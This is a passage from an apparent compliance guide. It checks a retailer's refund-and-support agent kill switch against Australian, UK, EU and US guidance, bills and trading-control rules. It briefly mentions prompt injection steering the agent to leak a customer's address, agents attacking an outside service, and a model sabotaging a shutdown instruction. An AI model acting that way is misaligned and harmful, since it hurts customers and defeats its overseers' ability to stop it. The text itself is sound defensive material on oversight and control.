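The retailer can measure what a false alarm costs during a live drill by counting the cases that reach staff while refunds are closed and the minutes staff spend on them. It can then use that cost instead of the assumed $20 when it next sets the threshold.

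## Checking a deployment against official guidance and law

An auditor, insurer or large customer may ask the retailer to show that its kill switch meets official requirements. Most official texts on agents are advice, and many of the binding rules on stopping automated systems apply to other kinds of business. The retailer therefore has to check who each text applies to as well as what it requires.

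### Advice from security agencies

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published the broadest guidance, which is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It carries no penalties and, according to its disclaimer, is general material, not legal advice.

The retailer's rollout stages and promotion checks already follow the agencies' advice to expand access and autonomy gradually. The agencies also advise reducing them after failures, so the retailer needs a way to return a live connector to an earlier stage, for example by requiring approval for every refund again. They separately recommend being able to restore an earlier version of the agent that is known to behave well, but this doesn't replace the ability to reduce the agent's autonomy.

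Operators should also develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. A drill that only times the kill switch tests containment, but not detection or recovery. The retailer could test all three by rehearsing a token theft, from the first alert to the reopening of the connector. The agencies don't set a maximum stopping time or a testing interval, so the retailer has to justify its own 30-second limit and three-month interval.

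The retailer will find it harder to meet the recommendation to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Refunds move money and order lookup can show home addresses, so a strict auditor could object to both connectors. But the same guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for those with high impact. Limiting the agent to refunds of up to $50 and sending larger ones to a supervisor is a reasonable answer if the retailer wrote down its assessment before launch. Letting the agent send free-form email to any address would be much harder to defend.

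The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026. The ability to "pull the plug" includes cutting the agent's network and model links, so connector flags alone do not meet the advice. The retailer also needs a tested firewall rule and a way to disable its model account. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also recommends monitoring higher-risk activity in real time, naming a person responsible for the agent's operation, and regularly reviewing whether its autonomy is still proportionate to the risk.

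Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that outside services should be able to tell easily whose agent is contacting them. The retailer's gateway can add the company's name and a contact address to each request, where the service allows it. If OpenAI's agents had carried this information in July, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact.

As of late November 2026, the NCSC does not seem to have published the formal guidance that will replace its interim advice. In mid-November, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still called the August advice interim. The NCSC published new advice on 24 November, but it covers defending against attackers who use agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A retailer can date its compliance file to record which version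 of the guidance it checked.

Australia's federal government has a technical standard for AI, with an addendum on agents. In a table of best practice, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning to contain harm and restore the last safe state. The matching requirement, under the words "Agencies must", covers only shutting down each agent's processes, decommissioning its data and memory, and removing or repurposing its tools and logs. It does not mention kill switches or rollback, so a government body could meet it with an orderly retirement procedure and no emergency stop.

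The addendum does not apply to a private retailer, but its list is useful for retiring a connector. Before removing anything, staff should copy the logs to separate storage and revoke the agent's tokens.

### The EU's stop requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. People overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to monitor it for anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse its output. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

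The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether one is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. There are two routes into the category, and lawmakers have postponed the duties for both:

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and the safety of critical infrastructure.
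- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, if that product needs an independent safety assessment.

An agent that answers delivery questions and pays small refunds is probably in neither group. If the retailer let it assess whether a customer could afford to pay by instalments, it would probably become high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. An internal agent that assigned warehouse shifts according to workers' behaviour could also be high-risk. The retailer should repeat this check whenever it adds a connector or gives the agent a new task.

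The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A retailer that built its own credit agent would have both sets of duties.

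Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a maximum time to stop. For the retailer's agent, a safe state could reasonably mean that no new refunds or emails go out, the queues are on hold, and waiting customers reach staff. A button that cancels a run but lets a blocking tool finish its refund, as Khan observed in several frameworks, would be hard to describe as halting the system. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have defined in advance, so a written pass condition for the switch would be useful evidence under both articles.

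#### Data protection law applies now

A retailer with customers in the EU or UK already has a binding duty, ahead of 2027. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK has kept in its own version, requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether they work. The article doesn't mention kill switches, but a retailer that relies on one to stop leaks of personal data would struggle to explain why it had never tested the switch.

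If the agent emailed Anna's address to a stranger, the retailer would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Slow detection does not use up any of the 72 hours, but it could mean the monitoring was inadequate.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects companies that deploy consumer-facing agents to be able to demonstrate compliance on an ongoing basis, according to Malcolm (2026) in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. Its guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would probably gain AI provisions, particularly on reporting incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

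### American proposals for model developers

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, is a bill and creates no duties unless it becomes law. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to outside users, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A retailer that rents such a model for its support agent would not have to comply.

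Covered companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the proposed fines at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

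Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies might meet the government's minimum and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. That objection seems stronger for fast attacks than for slow ones. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and officials can't issue an order until someone discovers that one is needed.

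The bill would still affect the retailer indirectly. According to Anadolu Agency, developers might have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and would notify affected users where possible. The retailer's refund agent could then be running on a model that had never passed the promotion checks. If the retailer's code recorded the model version with every call, the gateway could block refunds whenever the version changed unexpectedly.

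The retailer's lawyer should give the same reading to two other American proposals, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, and to California's order of 18 September 2026. The lawyer should start with the definitions, to see whether a duty falls on the company that develops a model, the company that hosts it or every business that uses it. Checking the current status is just as important, because a bill can change between its introduction and a vote.

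In mid-October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they "may also apply to deployers", as quoted in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

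According to the article, the agencies' guidance has two gaps that matter to a deployer. The agencies do not count actions caused by prompt injection as loss of control over an agent, so the gift-message attack on Anna would fall outside their definition. They also recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, its host machine and the network, but not the tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services to such companies, but a deployer that followed only the October practices would still need a separate plan for its connectors.

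### What trading firms already have to do

Financial regulators have required controls on automated trading for more than a decade. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 binds investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) binds brokers with direct access to a market. Both apply whether or not the software uses a language model, so an agent that chose trades for such a firm could fall under them. They are a useful example for a retailer because they are much more specific than the advice on agents.

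Article 12 of the EU regulation requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The function doesn't cover completed trades, because they have passed their commit point. For the retailer, the nearest equivalent to an unexecuted order is a refund still in its own queue.

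Other articles require something like a staged rollout. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, its positions, the venues it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat, and the system must disable the strategy at that limit until a designated employee turns it back on. The retailer's refund cap is weaker, because it lets new refunds through as old ones drop out of the rolling 24 hours. A fault that used up the cap every day could continue for weeks. Requiring a supervisor to reopen refunds whenever the agent reaches the cap before noon would prevent this.

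The regulation also requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and to assess and validate their systems and controls at least once a year. This assessment covers the kill functionality and includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. If the retailer's busiest hour in that period had 250 conversations, the equivalent would be a test at 500 an hour. Firms also need real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them.

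Rule 15c3-5 requires controls reasonably designed to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, look erroneous in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It does not mention a kill switch. With limited exceptions, the required controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A retailer would fail a similar requirement if only its helpdesk vendor could change the refund limit.

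The American rule prescribes no particular test or volume. The broker must review at least once a year whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Having to sign gives the executive a reason to ask for test results, but the signature is weak evidence that the controls work. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's trading software failed, and the SEC later fined the company $12 million for violating it.

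### Evidence an auditor can check

Tracing an agent's actions is a better check than reading the written policy, which shows only what the company intended. The auditor should pick several actions from an outside service's records, which the agent cannot edit, and trace each one back to the gateway log, the limits in force at the time and the person responsible. If possible, the auditor should also watch someone on the current shift shut off a connector.

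Independent product assessments can help with these checks. NCC Group, a security testing company, used an NCSC method to examine 72 claims about version 26.2 of FIOR's agent gateway. It found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, according to Biometric Update. Such an assessment is more useful than a vendor's own assurance, but it can't show that a particular customer has routed every connector through the gateway.

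In the table, "advice" means that no penalty follows directly from ignoring the text.

| Requirement | Source and force | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Expand access and autonomy in stages | Australian Signals Directorate, advice | Promotion checks dated before each stage, with the results and the approver's name |
| Reduce them after failures | Australian Signals Directorate, advice | A log entry or drill in which a connector returned to an earlier stage |
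| Test incident response | Australian Signals Directorate, advice | Drill reports from first alert to reopening, with defects and retests |
| Halt the agent at once, including network and model links | NCSC, interim advice | Separate timed tests of the gateway, firewall rule and model account |
| Let others identify the agent | NCSC, interim advice | A request as the outside service received it, showing the company's name |
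| Decommission securely | Digital Transformation Agency, for Australian government agencies | The service's refusal of each old token, and copies of the logs |
| Stop in a safe state | AI Act, Article 14, binding for high-risk systems from the postponed dates | A written definition of the safe state, and outside records showing no later effects |
| Give trained people authority to intervene | AI Act, Article 26, same scope and dates | Shift rota, training records, and a stop by someone who did not build the switch |
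| Test security measures regularly | Data protection law, binding now | Test results for the version in use, counted separately for each case |
| Report serious data breaches within 72 hours | Data protection law, binding now | A rehearsed notice, and a record of when staff became aware of each incident |
| Cancel any or all waiting orders and trace each one | Regulation 2017/589, binding for EU investment firms | The queue before and after a stop, with an agent's identity on every item |
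| Stress-test controls at twice the recent peak | Regulation 2017/589, binding for EU investment firms | The test's volume beside the six-month record it came from |
| Block orders over preset limits | Rule 15c3-5, binding for US brokers with market access | A refused test order, and a list of who can change the limit |
| Review controls and certify them yearly | Rule 15c3-5, binding for US brokers with market access | The signed certificate and the review behind it |
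| Be able to throttle or shut down a model | AI Kill Switch Act, a bill covering large developers | From a retailer, only its plan for losing the model and a test of its flags on any backup |
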